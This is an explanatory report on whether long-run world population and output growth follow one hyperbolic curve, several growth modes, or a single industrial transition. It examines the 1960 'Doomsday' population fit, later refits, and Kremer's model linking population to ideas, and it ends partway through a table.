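# Accelerating growth in human history: one singularity, several, or a single transition

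## What it means to say that history contains a singularity

The world economy grows much faster today than it did in antiquity or the Middle Ages, but economists and forecasters disagree about how that acceleration happened. Some see one long acceleration, in which population and output grew at higher rates as they got larger. If extended forward, such a curve reaches infinity at a specific date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden jumps, and call the jumps singularities. A third group thinks the evidence supports only one acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution of the 18th and 19th centuries. These views have different implications for whether growth will speed up again.

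Most of these writers track gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services that the world produces in a year, corrected for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put GWP at $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000, and at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, both in 1990 dollars. Because nobody kept accounts in 10,000 BCE, the early figure is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's value for a year of bare subsistence.

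That multiplication makes sense only if people lived near subsistence. Economists call this the Malthusian condition, after Thomas Malthus. When output rises, for example because of a better way to grow wheat, the population grows and absorbs the gain, so income per person barely changes. Roodman takes this to describe most of humanity until about 1800, so for most of history GWP grows at roughly the same rate as population. This makes early GWP much easier to estimate, but the oldest GWP figures then add little information to the population estimates.

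### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. For GWP, it is roughly the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of income per person, and under the Malthusian condition the income part is close to zero. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. It is about 70 divided by the percentage, so 35 years at 2% and 700 years at 0.1%.

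Exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, so the doubling time stays fixed. It can be slow, as in a population that doubles every 900 years. Growth in the modern United States has been close to exponential. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, describes it as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. World output over ten thousand years appears to fit this pattern, at least at a coarse scale. It doubled in the 19 years to 2019, whereas Roodman says the earliest doublings surely took millennia.

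### The growth equation

One equation covers both kinds of growth. Three researchers applied it to world population in 1960, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a version with random shocks to GWP:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the population or economy, dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, and s is a positive constant that sets the general pace. Dividing both sides by y turns the left side into the growth rate:

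growth rate = s·y^B

The exponent B describes how strongly an economy's growth rate depends on its size. If B = 0, y^B is always 1, so the growth rate is constant at s and growth is exponential. If B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises with size, but less than proportionally. With B = 0.5, for example, an economy has to quadruple in size before its growth rate doubles. Roodman estimates that B is 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE.

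Growth with B above 0 is called hyperbolic, although some authors reserve that word for B = 1. Evidence that the growth rate was not strictly proportional to size counts against B = 1 but not against a singularity, because any B above 0 produces one.

To see why, collect the terms in y on one side, which gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt, and integrate from a starting size y₀ at time zero:

y^−B = y₀^−B − sBt

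The right-hand side begins as a positive number and falls by the same amount, sB, every year. It must hit zero after a finite time. But y^−B is 1 divided by y^B, and that fraction can shrink to zero only if y grows without limit. So the curve, which one can also write as y = (y₀^−B − sBt)^(−1/B), reaches infinity at the time

t_c = y₀^−B / (sB)

When B = 0, the derivation fails because it would divide by zero. The solution is instead the exponential y₀·e^(st), which is finite at every date.

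The formula for t_c has a more useful form. The growth rate at the start is s·y₀^B, so y₀^−B/s is simply 1 divided by that rate, and

remaining time = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The remaining time no longer depends on s or the units of y. With growth of 2% a year, it is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years, if B = 1, and 100 years if B = 0.5. The table compares the B = 1 case with an economy that starts at the same size and keeps growing at 2%.

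| Years from the start | Size at a steady 2% | Size with B = 1 | Growth rate with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The two economies are hard to tell apart for the first 25 years, and nearly all of the divergence comes in the last ten. The accelerating economy first doubles in 25 years, rather than the 35 it would take at a constant 2%, because its growth rate keeps rising.

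Counting doublings also shows the result without calculus. When B = 1, each time a quantity doubles, its proportional growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the sum 1,000 + 500 + 250 + 125 + … approaches 2,000, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. After ten doublings, the quantity is about a thousand times its original size and about two years of the 2,000 are left.

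When B is smaller, the doublings shorten more slowly and take longer in total. Each doubling takes 1/2^B times as long as the one before, which is about 71% as long when B = 0.5 and 93% as long when B = 0.1. If the first doubling again takes 1,000 years, all the doublings together take roughly 3,400 years when B = 0.5 and 15,000 years when B = 0.1. The total has no limit only at B = 0, where the doublings never get any shorter.

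A quantity can keep accelerating forever and still be finite at every date, as it would if its growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each decade. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of growth models, calls it a "Type I" growth explosion when the growth rate rises without bound over time, and a "Type II" explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. To establish a singularity in the mathematical sense, one therefore has to show both that growth rates rose and that they rose with size in roughly the way the equation requires.

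Real data don't fit the equation neatly. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports International Monetary Fund figures from October 2026 that show world growth of 3.5% in 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026. With B = 1, the singularity is 29 years away at the first rate and 32 at the second, so one slower year moves its date from about 2054 to about 2058. A more serious problem is that the equation alone does not allow an economy to grow more slowly as it gets larger. Anyone who fits it to history has to add an account of shocks, and much of the later argument is about how large a departure can reasonably be attributed to chance.

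### Three senses of "singularity"

Hardly anyone thinks that output will actually become infinite. Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules this out, along with exponential growth that lasts for ever. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that a curve with a singularity can still describe growth accurately for a long period, then stop applying when factors that the model leaves out begin to matter. He quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, for whom singularities of this kind "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". That seems right, but the equation implies only that the pattern must break before a certain date. It does not show whether the break will be a burst of growth that runs into some limit, a collapse, or a gentle levelling off.

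"Singularity" can mean a fitted curve that reaches infinity, but Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature on technology, several of them overlapping. Two other meanings matter for economic history. One is a jump to a much faster growth rate, and the other is a transformation so deep that people living before it could not foresee life after it.

The economist Robin Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a jump. His IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, defines it as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by very rapid change. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, starts with a similar idea, that information technology might cross a boundary after which economic growth would rise rapidly. Later, however, the paper uses singularity "in the sense of unbounded growth", which is much closer to the mathematical meaning. Such shifts in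 meaning are common, and they make it easy to mistake evidence of a jump for evidence of a curve that ends at infinity.

The idea of an unforeseeable transformation goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes the passage and ties the word to the creation of superhuman intelligence, "a point where our models must be discarded". This meaning doesn't require a particular growth rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that it is even hard to reconcile with curve-fitting, because extrapolating a smooth trend to a date requires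 knowing a good deal about a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

The Industrial Revolution fits some meanings of "singularity" much better than others. It easily qualifies as a jump in the growth rate. Using estimates by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, Hanson calculates that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Those doubling times correspond to growth of roughly 0.08% and 4.6% a year. The industrial rate looks high next to the IMF's current figures, but even 3.1% would be about forty times the farming rate.

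Whether people could have foreseen it is harder to test. Roodman writes that both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions were "hardly foreseen", and Hanson remarks that our economy would stupefy a Roman merchant. These are judgments rather than measurements, but they are plausible. An observer in 1700 who knew only that world output had taken centuries to double had little reason to expect that it would one day double within a single working life.

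Yet output never came near infinity. The growth rate moved from one finite value to another and then stayed remarkably steady in the leading economies. By Roodman's figures, US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Two exponential curves joined end to end are finite at every date, however abruptly the growth rate changes where they meet.

On a pure hyperbolic curve, by contrast, growth is always slightly faster than before, and no past date stands out as a turning point. When Roodman plots gross world product on axes that turn such a curve into a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples". The number of singularities in history therefore depends on what the word means. There have been none in the mathematical sense, and it is unclear whether the record points to one ahead. If the word means a jump, there may have been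 one, two or more.

### Three readings of the record

On the continuous-acceleration view, history is a single process in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and the Industrial Revolution was a fast stretch of it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports, using DeLong's data, that growth rates increased roughly linearly with the size of the world economy. Someone who holds this view would treat the steady growth of recent decades as a temporary departure, and would expect growth to accelerate again until some limit stops the acceleration.

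The growth-mode view divides history into a few eras of roughly exponential growth. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world product as a combination of three such modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within an era, the growth rate does not rise as the economy gets larger. On this view, the growth rate should stay near its present level until a new mode takes over, and then jump, perhaps by a very large factor.

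Proponents of the single-transition view accept one well-attested acceleration, around the Industrial Revolution, and doubt that the earlier data can establish any trend. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence as a long hyperbolic trend. If this view is right, history gives less reason to expect another acceleration. One could still happen, but the case for it would have to rest on something specific, such as a new technology, rather than on the long-run pattern of growth.

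All three camps agree that growth sped up enormously in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, so that episode does little to help decide between them. The long interval between the spread of farming and about 1500 is more informative. If the continuous-acceleration view is right, growth rates should have risen substantially during those millennia, as population and output increased many times over. Hanson's model implies that they stayed roughly flat once farming had taken hold. A single transition is compatible with either flat or irregular growth rates, as long as they show no sustained rise. But the figures for this period are poor. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who leans towards continuous acceleration, calls the past data only a reasonable but ambiguous fit to that view.

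## Fitting a curve to world population

The most famous singularity in human history came from population figures rather than output. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, so one can check the forecast, and also check the curve against six more decades of data.

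### The 1960 formula

Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it becomes more crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Its size then follows an S-shaped "logistic" curve and levels off, roughly as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures able to communicate might behave differently, because they can form coalitions until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition is more versatile, so it may cope better with hazards and improve living conditions. If so, the growth rate should rise as the population grows.

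They turned this into the growth equation of the previous section and let the data choose the exponent B. The data were 24 published estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, minus any that seemed to be copied from one another. Least squares, which finds the parameters that minimise the squared gaps between curve and data, gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive in year t. The stated margins were 5.5 years on the date, 8% on the numerator and 0.009 on the exponent, and the typical gap between curve and data was about 7%. The exponent 0.99 is 1/B, so B is 1.01, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. It also makes the growth rate equal to 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or about 1.5% in 1960 and nearly 10% with ten years to go.

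The estimate had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so it was too imprecise to give an exact day. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains the choice of 13 November as a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday.

The infinity was not meant literally either. The article's subtitle made the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster was using the equation to get attention for population control. He thought people who feared mass starvation were wrong, because technology had always kept pace with population growth. Our great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". To prevent this, the article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

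The original paper also extended the curve backwards. This gives a population of 200,000 a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper anticipated this objection, arguing that its assumption of communication loses its meaning that far back, so it did not really offer one curve for all of human existence.

### The letters and the forecast

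Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". In March 1961 the journal printed a first batch of letters, including one by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) under the title *Doomsday*, with a reply from von Foerster and his co-authors defending both the mathematics and the conclusion. They replied again in April 1962 with a note on "projections" versus "forecasts".

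IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports one objection to the model, that it neglected practical limits on how fast people can multiply. This is plainly right about the end of the curve. With one year left, the formula requires growth of 99% a year. If a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, each would have to bear about four children that year. But the objection is much weaker for the first few decades after 1960, when the required growth was well within human capacity.

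The formula did quite well in those decades. The table below takes the years in which population passed each billion from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the 2023 figure from the World Bank count that Yakovenko uses. For comparison, the last column starts from the actual population in 1960 and adds 1.5% a year, the formula's growth rate for that year.

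| Year | People alive (billions) | 1960 formula | Steady 1.5% from 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 54 | 7.7 |

In 1975, when population was more than a tenth above the curve, James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" Stuart Umpleby returned to the question in 1987, in a note listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* as "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still above the curve that year. According to IBTimes UK, the formula was more accurate during the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

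The actual population fell below the curve about halfway to doomsday. IBTimes UK puts this at around 1993, while *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, a conference talk by Willms, has population still above the curve in 1994. The growth rate had stopped following the formula well before that. By Johansen and Sornette's figures, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, whereas the formula's growth rate passed 2.1% in about 1980 and kept climbing. Umpleby was therefore right about the number of people, although growth had already stopped following the formula. Population stayed above the curve for some years only because it had built up a lead.

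If population has grown by a little under 1% a year since the 2023 count, about 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" had called for roughly that cut, but it happened without the "peoplo-stat", the population-control mechanism the paper proposed.

I think the formula deserves less credit for the decades when it was accurate than the 1987 title suggests, given the last column of the table.

 

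Assuming constant growth of 1.5% a year gives a slightly more accurate world population than the formula for 1974 and 1999, a slightly less accurate one for 1987, and one within 5% of the actual figure for 2023. The formula's accuracy in the decades when it fit well is therefore only weak evidence for hyperbolic growth.

### How well the curve fits the past

Falling birth rates are a good explanation for why the pattern ended when it did, so the failed forecast does not show that the curve fit earlier centuries badly. That fit has to be tested separately, and it now looks worse than the 7% figure suggests.

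The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1 CE and 445 million for around 1600. Johansen and Sornette, using United Nations data, put the population at roughly 300 million in the earlier period and 600 million in the later one. Population therefore grew nearly fivefold over those sixteen centuries according to the formula, but only doubled according to the United Nations figures. Early estimates are uncertain, but a threefold error at the start of the series is far outside the original margin.

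A graph of 1/N against time makes such problems easier to see. When B = 1, 1/N falls by the same amount every year, as derived earlier, so the graph is a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Under exponential growth, 1/N shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the graph flattens and never reaches zero. A steeper slope means a faster hyperbola, and a bend means the process has changed or B is not 1.

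Von Foerster and colleagues instead plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the years remaining. That graph is straight only if one has already chosen the right end date. The 1/N graph needs no such choice. Its slope is easy to calculate from the same milestones, with N in billions:

| Period | Fall in 1/N per century |
|---|---|
| 1–1600 CE | 0.10 |
| 1600–1804 | 0.33 |
| 1804–1927 | 0.41 |
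| 1927–1960 | 0.51 |
| 1960–1974 | 0.60 |
| 1974–1987 | 0.38 |
| 1987–1999 | 0.28 |
| 1999–2023 | 0.18 |

A single hyperbola with B = 1 would give the same number in every row. The slope more than triples after 1600, keeps rising until the 1970s, and then falls by more than two thirds. Population growth accelerated strongly, but these figures do not lie on one straight line.

The 1/N graph magnifies the smallest and oldest populations. With N in billions, a population of 4.5 million in 10,000 BCE gives a 1/N of 222. A 10% error in that estimate moves the point by about 20, while the total fall in 1/N since 1 CE is only about 3. Unless a researcher weights the data carefully, a straight line fitted to all twelve thousand years depends mainly on the least reliable numbers.

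### Later fits and their end dates

Researchers who repeated the fit with newer data agree that population grew faster than exponentially over the long run, but they disagree about how many curves describe that growth and when the curve goes to infinity. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fitted straight lines to 1/N and found three separate hyperbolic episodes. He does not give the dates at which these curves go to infinity, but they can be calculated from the slopes and intercepts of his lines.

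| Fit | Period | Curve reaches infinity in |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1–1958 CE | 2026 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | 1–1998 CE | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | 1–1998 CE | 2052 ± 10 |
| Nielsen | 10,000–500 BCE | 103 CE |
| Nielsen | 500–1200 CE | 2013 |
| Nielsen | 1400–1950 CE | 2037 |
| Yakovenko | 10,000 BCE–1700 CE | 3130 |
| Yakovenko | 1700–2000 CE | 2030 |

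Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists, made the most ambitious claim, that population and the economy share a critical date of 2052 ± 10. When they fixed the end date in advance, the curve fitted population reasonably well with 2030, 2040 or 2050, and world output satisfactorily with 2040, 2050 or 2060. When they instead estimated the date from the population data, they got 2078. They then added oscillations that get faster as the singularity approaches, and got 2056 for population and 2053 for the Dow Jones share index.

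The agreement between those two dates is less impressive than it looks. The version with oscillations has seven adjustable parameters, and the population series has few points. When Johansen and Sornette dropped the data after 1970, the result changed significantly. For the Dow Jones, they discarded most candidate fits because the parameters fell outside a range they had set in advance, based partly on earlier studies of stock market crashes. Under the fit they chose, the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 by 2018–2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

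They also had to explain why population growth had been slowing since 1970, some 80 years before the critical date. They answered that real systems never reach a singularity. A coin spinning to rest on a table, for example, turns faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. The slowdown in population growth could be a sign that humanity is entering a similar transition. The reply is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both faster and slower growth before 2052 would be compatible with it.

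### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The end dates vary because a later date makes the curve less steep in recent years and a larger exponent makes it steeper again, so the two can change together with little effect on the fit. In Johansen and Sornette's population data, the exponent is 0.88 for an end date of 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. When the date is fitted too, the exponent is 1.9. These exponents correspond to values of B from about 1.1 down to 0.5, which imply quite different relationships between growth and population size. Johansen and Sornette call this kind of fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions match the data almost equally well.

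Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give a related warning from physics that a fit made far from the singularity can look excellent and still have large errors in its parameters. They prefer to plot the reciprocal of the growth rate, which should fall in a straight line to zero whatever the value of B. On that test, the 1960 formula works very well for about 290 years of the industrial era, then fails from roughly the 1960s. They find long stretches of near-exponential growth before the industrial era, and more than five centuries around the Roman period in which population hardly grew.

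Even a precise fit would not show which feedback process produced the growth, or whether the same one operated throughout. Yakovenko points out that several authors have derived the same equation from different mechanisms. In one, people add to knowledge, and knowledge lets population grow. In another, a rising share price attracts money, which pushes the price up further. The equation describes any two quantities that feed each other in this way.

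Nielsen's first episode shows the risk of extrapolating a fitted curve. His line, fitted to the data up to 500 BCE, predicts infinite population around 103 CE, but between 500 BCE and 500 CE growth shifted to a much slower path. He estimates that the growth rate fell from about 0.25% a year to 0.07%, although there were more people. The larger population therefore did not sustain the earlier acceleration, whatever had caused it.

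### One curve or several regimes

Yakovenko divides the past differently. He finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, with population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years, or growing about 0.036% a year. (His abstract gives 2,080 years, which looks like a misprint because only 2,800 agrees with his other results.) Over those seven millennia population rose about twelvefold, but the growth rate on his fitted curve rose by only about 12%. If the growth rate had been proportional to population, it would also have risen about twelvefold.

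After 3000 BCE growth began to accelerate, but slowly. Yakovenko describes the whole period up to 1700 with a growth rate that has two parts, one constant and one proportional to population:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

While N is small, the constant part dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second part comes to dominate and the curve becomes hyperbolic. With T at 2,800 years and C at 1.09 × 10¹² person-years, the curve would not reach infinity until 3130, and it would put today's population at about 0.8 billion, a tenth of the real figure.

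The data depart from that curve around 1693, when about 580 million people were alive. From 1700 to 2000 the same equation fits only with new constants. C falls to about a quarter of its former value, so population growth roughly quadruples, and the end date becomes 2030, eleven centuries earlier. According to the 1960 article, Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence of her time, but with Yakovenko's data and curve she would have been off by about 1,100 years.

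Yakovenko attributes the change in 1693 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, citing a nearly linear relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. That relation shows that the two rose together, but not that fuel caused the change, which came well before most of the world burned much coal. Nielsen uses the same kind of graph to deny that there was any industrial take-off, because his line runs straight from 1400 to 1950. He and Yakovenko used different population estimates, and they also disagree about the early millennia, where Nielsen has the growth rate rising about 25-fold between 10,000 and 500 BCE. Much of the dispute is about these estimates, so better curve-fitting will not settle it.

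Yakovenko's forecast deserves the same caution as the earlier ones. To avoid an infinite population, he rounds off the curve so that it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, and the estimate of 8.3 billion for November 2026 is already above his maximum. His 2030 date also depends on how he chose to round the curve, since he reports that peaks in 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 but not the later slowdown.

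His division of the past does not depend on that forecast. If the division is right, the fast hyperbola of 1700–2000 covers 300 of the past 12,000 years, and about seven of the roughly eleven population doublings since 10,000 BCE happened before it began. It would still be true that growth tended to speed up as population rose, at least after 3000 BCE. But the fast hyperbola would not describe the earlier millennia, and its good fit would not be evidence about them.

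## Why more people might mean faster growth

Proponents of the continuous-acceleration view usually explain why a larger population should grow faster by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turns this loop into a short model and compares it with a million years of population estimates. If the model is right, the loop explains why the 1960 formula worked, and growth should have been speeding up long before the steam engine.

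### Ideas can be shared

Any number of farmers can copy the design of a plough at once, and inventing it takes the same effort whether ten people use it or ten million. Economists call such a design nonrival, unlike the plough itself, which only one farmer can use at a time.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, imagines a second copy of every factory, with all its workers. Output would double without any new ideas, because both sets of factories can use the same designs. If the stock of ideas doubled as well, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

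Because discoveries can be shared, a large population can be an advantage, whereas Malthus saw each new person as another mouth to feed from the same land. The economist Simon Kuznets pointed out in 1960 that a larger population also contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. If one person in a million makes a useful discovery, 5 million people produce five discoveries and 500 million produce 500, and each person can use them all.

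The most populous countries need not grow fastest, because ideas cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was much richer because it was better able to use technology invented elsewhere. In his model, growth depends on the number of people who can eventually learn from one another.

### Deriving accelerating growth

The model starts with output, Y. Let N be the number of people, L the amount of land, and A the level of technology, which determines how much a given number of people can produce on a given area:

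Y = A · N^α · L^(1−α)

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the number of people on the same land raises output but does not double it. Since the amount of land is fixed, one can set L to 1 and drop it. Dividing by N then gives income per person:

Y/N = A / N^(1−α)

Better technology raises income, and crowding lowers it. Next comes the Malthusian condition, which Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, examine by comparing countries. Kremer uses an extreme version, in which population adjusts at once and income never leaves a fixed level c. Setting Y/N equal to c and solving for N gives

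N = (A/c)^(1/(1−α))

Kremer considers one third a generous estimate for 1−α, which is the share of output that goes to landowners. With that value the exponent is 3, so a doubling of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people at the same income. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology:

growth rate of N = growth rate of A / (1−α)

The remaining assumption concerns invention. Suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage. Then

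growth rate of A = g·N

where g is research productivity per person. Substituting this into the previous equation gives Kremer's result:

growth rate of N = (g/(1−α)) · N

This is the growth equation from the start of the report with B = 1. The link from people to ideas is essential. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially. If technology did not improve at all, population would level off at the number the land could feed.

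One objection is that some crowded countries have been too poor to do much research. Kremer accounts for this by letting research productivity rise with income. If land's share of output is one third, adding people would then reduce total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. In the model, this problem disappears over long periods because population grows as technology improves, which keeps income per person constant.

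### When ideas get harder to find

It is less plausible that each invention raises technology by the same percentage however much people already know. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kremer therefore also considers a more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

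dA/dt = g · N^ψ · A^φ

The exponent ψ describes what extra people contribute. It is 1 if twice as many people have twice as many ideas, lower if they duplicate one another's work, and higher if they help one another by specialising. The exponent φ describes the effect of existing knowledge. If φ is 1, each idea adds a constant percentage to knowledge, as before, but if φ is 0, it adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as knowledge grows.

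Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, g · N^ψ / A^(1−φ). Under the Malthusian condition A is proportional to N^(1−α), so the growth rate of population is proportional to N^B, with

B = ψ − (1−α)(1−φ)

Growth accelerates whenever ψ is greater than (1−α)(1−φ). In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (1999) derives a slightly more general version of this inequality and describes it as a race between technical progress and the limits of a fixed supply of land.

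The table shows what happens when technology doubles and population grows eightfold, with ψ = 1 and α = 2/3.

| φ | Research needed for a 1% improvement | Growth rate | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unchanged | 8 times as high | 1 |
| 0 | 2 times as much | 4 times as high | 0.67 |
| −1 | 4 times as much | 2 times as high | 0.33 |
| −2 | 8 times as much | unchanged | 0 |
| −3 | 16 times as much | half as high | −0.33 |

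Growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get much harder to find, as long as the number of people looking for them rises even faster. This is why Roodman thinks falling returns to research are compatible with accelerating growth. His estimate of B for world output, 0.55, would fit a φ between 0 and −1.

But the acceleration does stop at φ = −2, and nobody knows the historical value of φ. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, and that the result depends on the method of estimation. When technology grows steadily, 1−φ equals ψ times the growth rate of research effort, divided by the growth rate of technology, so the estimate of φ depends on how research effort is measured. Kremer measured it by population, which he took to be growing at 1%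 a year while technology grew at 2%. Assuming that B was 1 in the past, this gives φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. The number of researchers has grown faster than population, so counting researchers instead gives a lower φ. If their number grew by 6% a year while technology grew by 2%, and ψ were 1, φ would be −2 and the model would no longer predict hyperbolic growth.

The chip example weakens the prediction less than it seems to. If density doubled every two years for four decades, an 18-fold rise in research means each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before. A whole economy with that pattern would have a B of about 0.93. But the prediction depends on the figure for the whole economy, and Bloom and colleagues find ideas getting harder to find in every area they examine. Modern laboratories are also a doubtful guide to how quickly farmers ran out of easy improvements to ploughs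 and crops, so Garfinkel's objection makes the prediction uncertain but doesn't show that it was wrong.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the model on population estimates that start a million years ago with *Homo erectus*, whom he included because they made tools. He divided the record into 37 periods and fitted a straight line to the average growth rate in each period against the population at its start. The line should slope upwards from the origin if the simple model is right, and be flat if technology improved independently of population.

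The line sloped upwards, with each additional billion people associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.03), and the intercept was close to zero. The result changed little when he dropped the data from before 200 BCE, and three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. When he estimated B from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, which he advised taking "with a grain of salt" and which depended on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960.

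Kremer also argued that random errors in the data would hide the pattern rather than create it. If a population estimate is too low, growth up to the next estimate looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. The argument is fair for random errors, but it doesn't help if the early figures are mostly guesses, a problem discussed in a later section.

A more basic difficulty is that population and its growth rate were both far higher after 1750 than before, so a few recent data points can produce the slope. Garfinkel imagines a history with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards. Fitting the equation to that history would also give a B above zero, even though it has no feedback loop. When he fitted the equation to real population estimates using only the data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, B lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth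 but excludes strict proportionality. Giving longer periods more weight raised B significantly above zero for most of the record, but this result depended mainly on one data point, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

Kremer expected some doubt about the earlier periods. He found a significant relationship between population size and growth rate at every date after 4000 BCE when he gave longer periods more weight. He also gave average growth rates to show that the trend predated industrialization. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and by 0.073% a year from 1 to 1600 CE.

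These averages do rise, but not as the simple model requires. His table gives a population of 5 million halfway between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and 220 million in 800 CE, halfway through the later period. Population was 44 times as large, but the growth rate had only doubled. The largest increase in the growth rate, about fiftyfold, came with the start of farming, and it looks at least as much like a jump between growth modes as like a smooth acceleration. The figures are still consistent with a B well below 1, which, as Roodman reminded Garfinkel, would be enough for a singularity.

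### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test compares regions that had almost no contact with one another until about 1500, so it does not depend on the Industrial Revolution. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have moved ahead.

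By 1500, the regions ranked in technology as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas came second, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and Australia third, with a population of hunter-gatherers. Tasmania, by Kremer's account, lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

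| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
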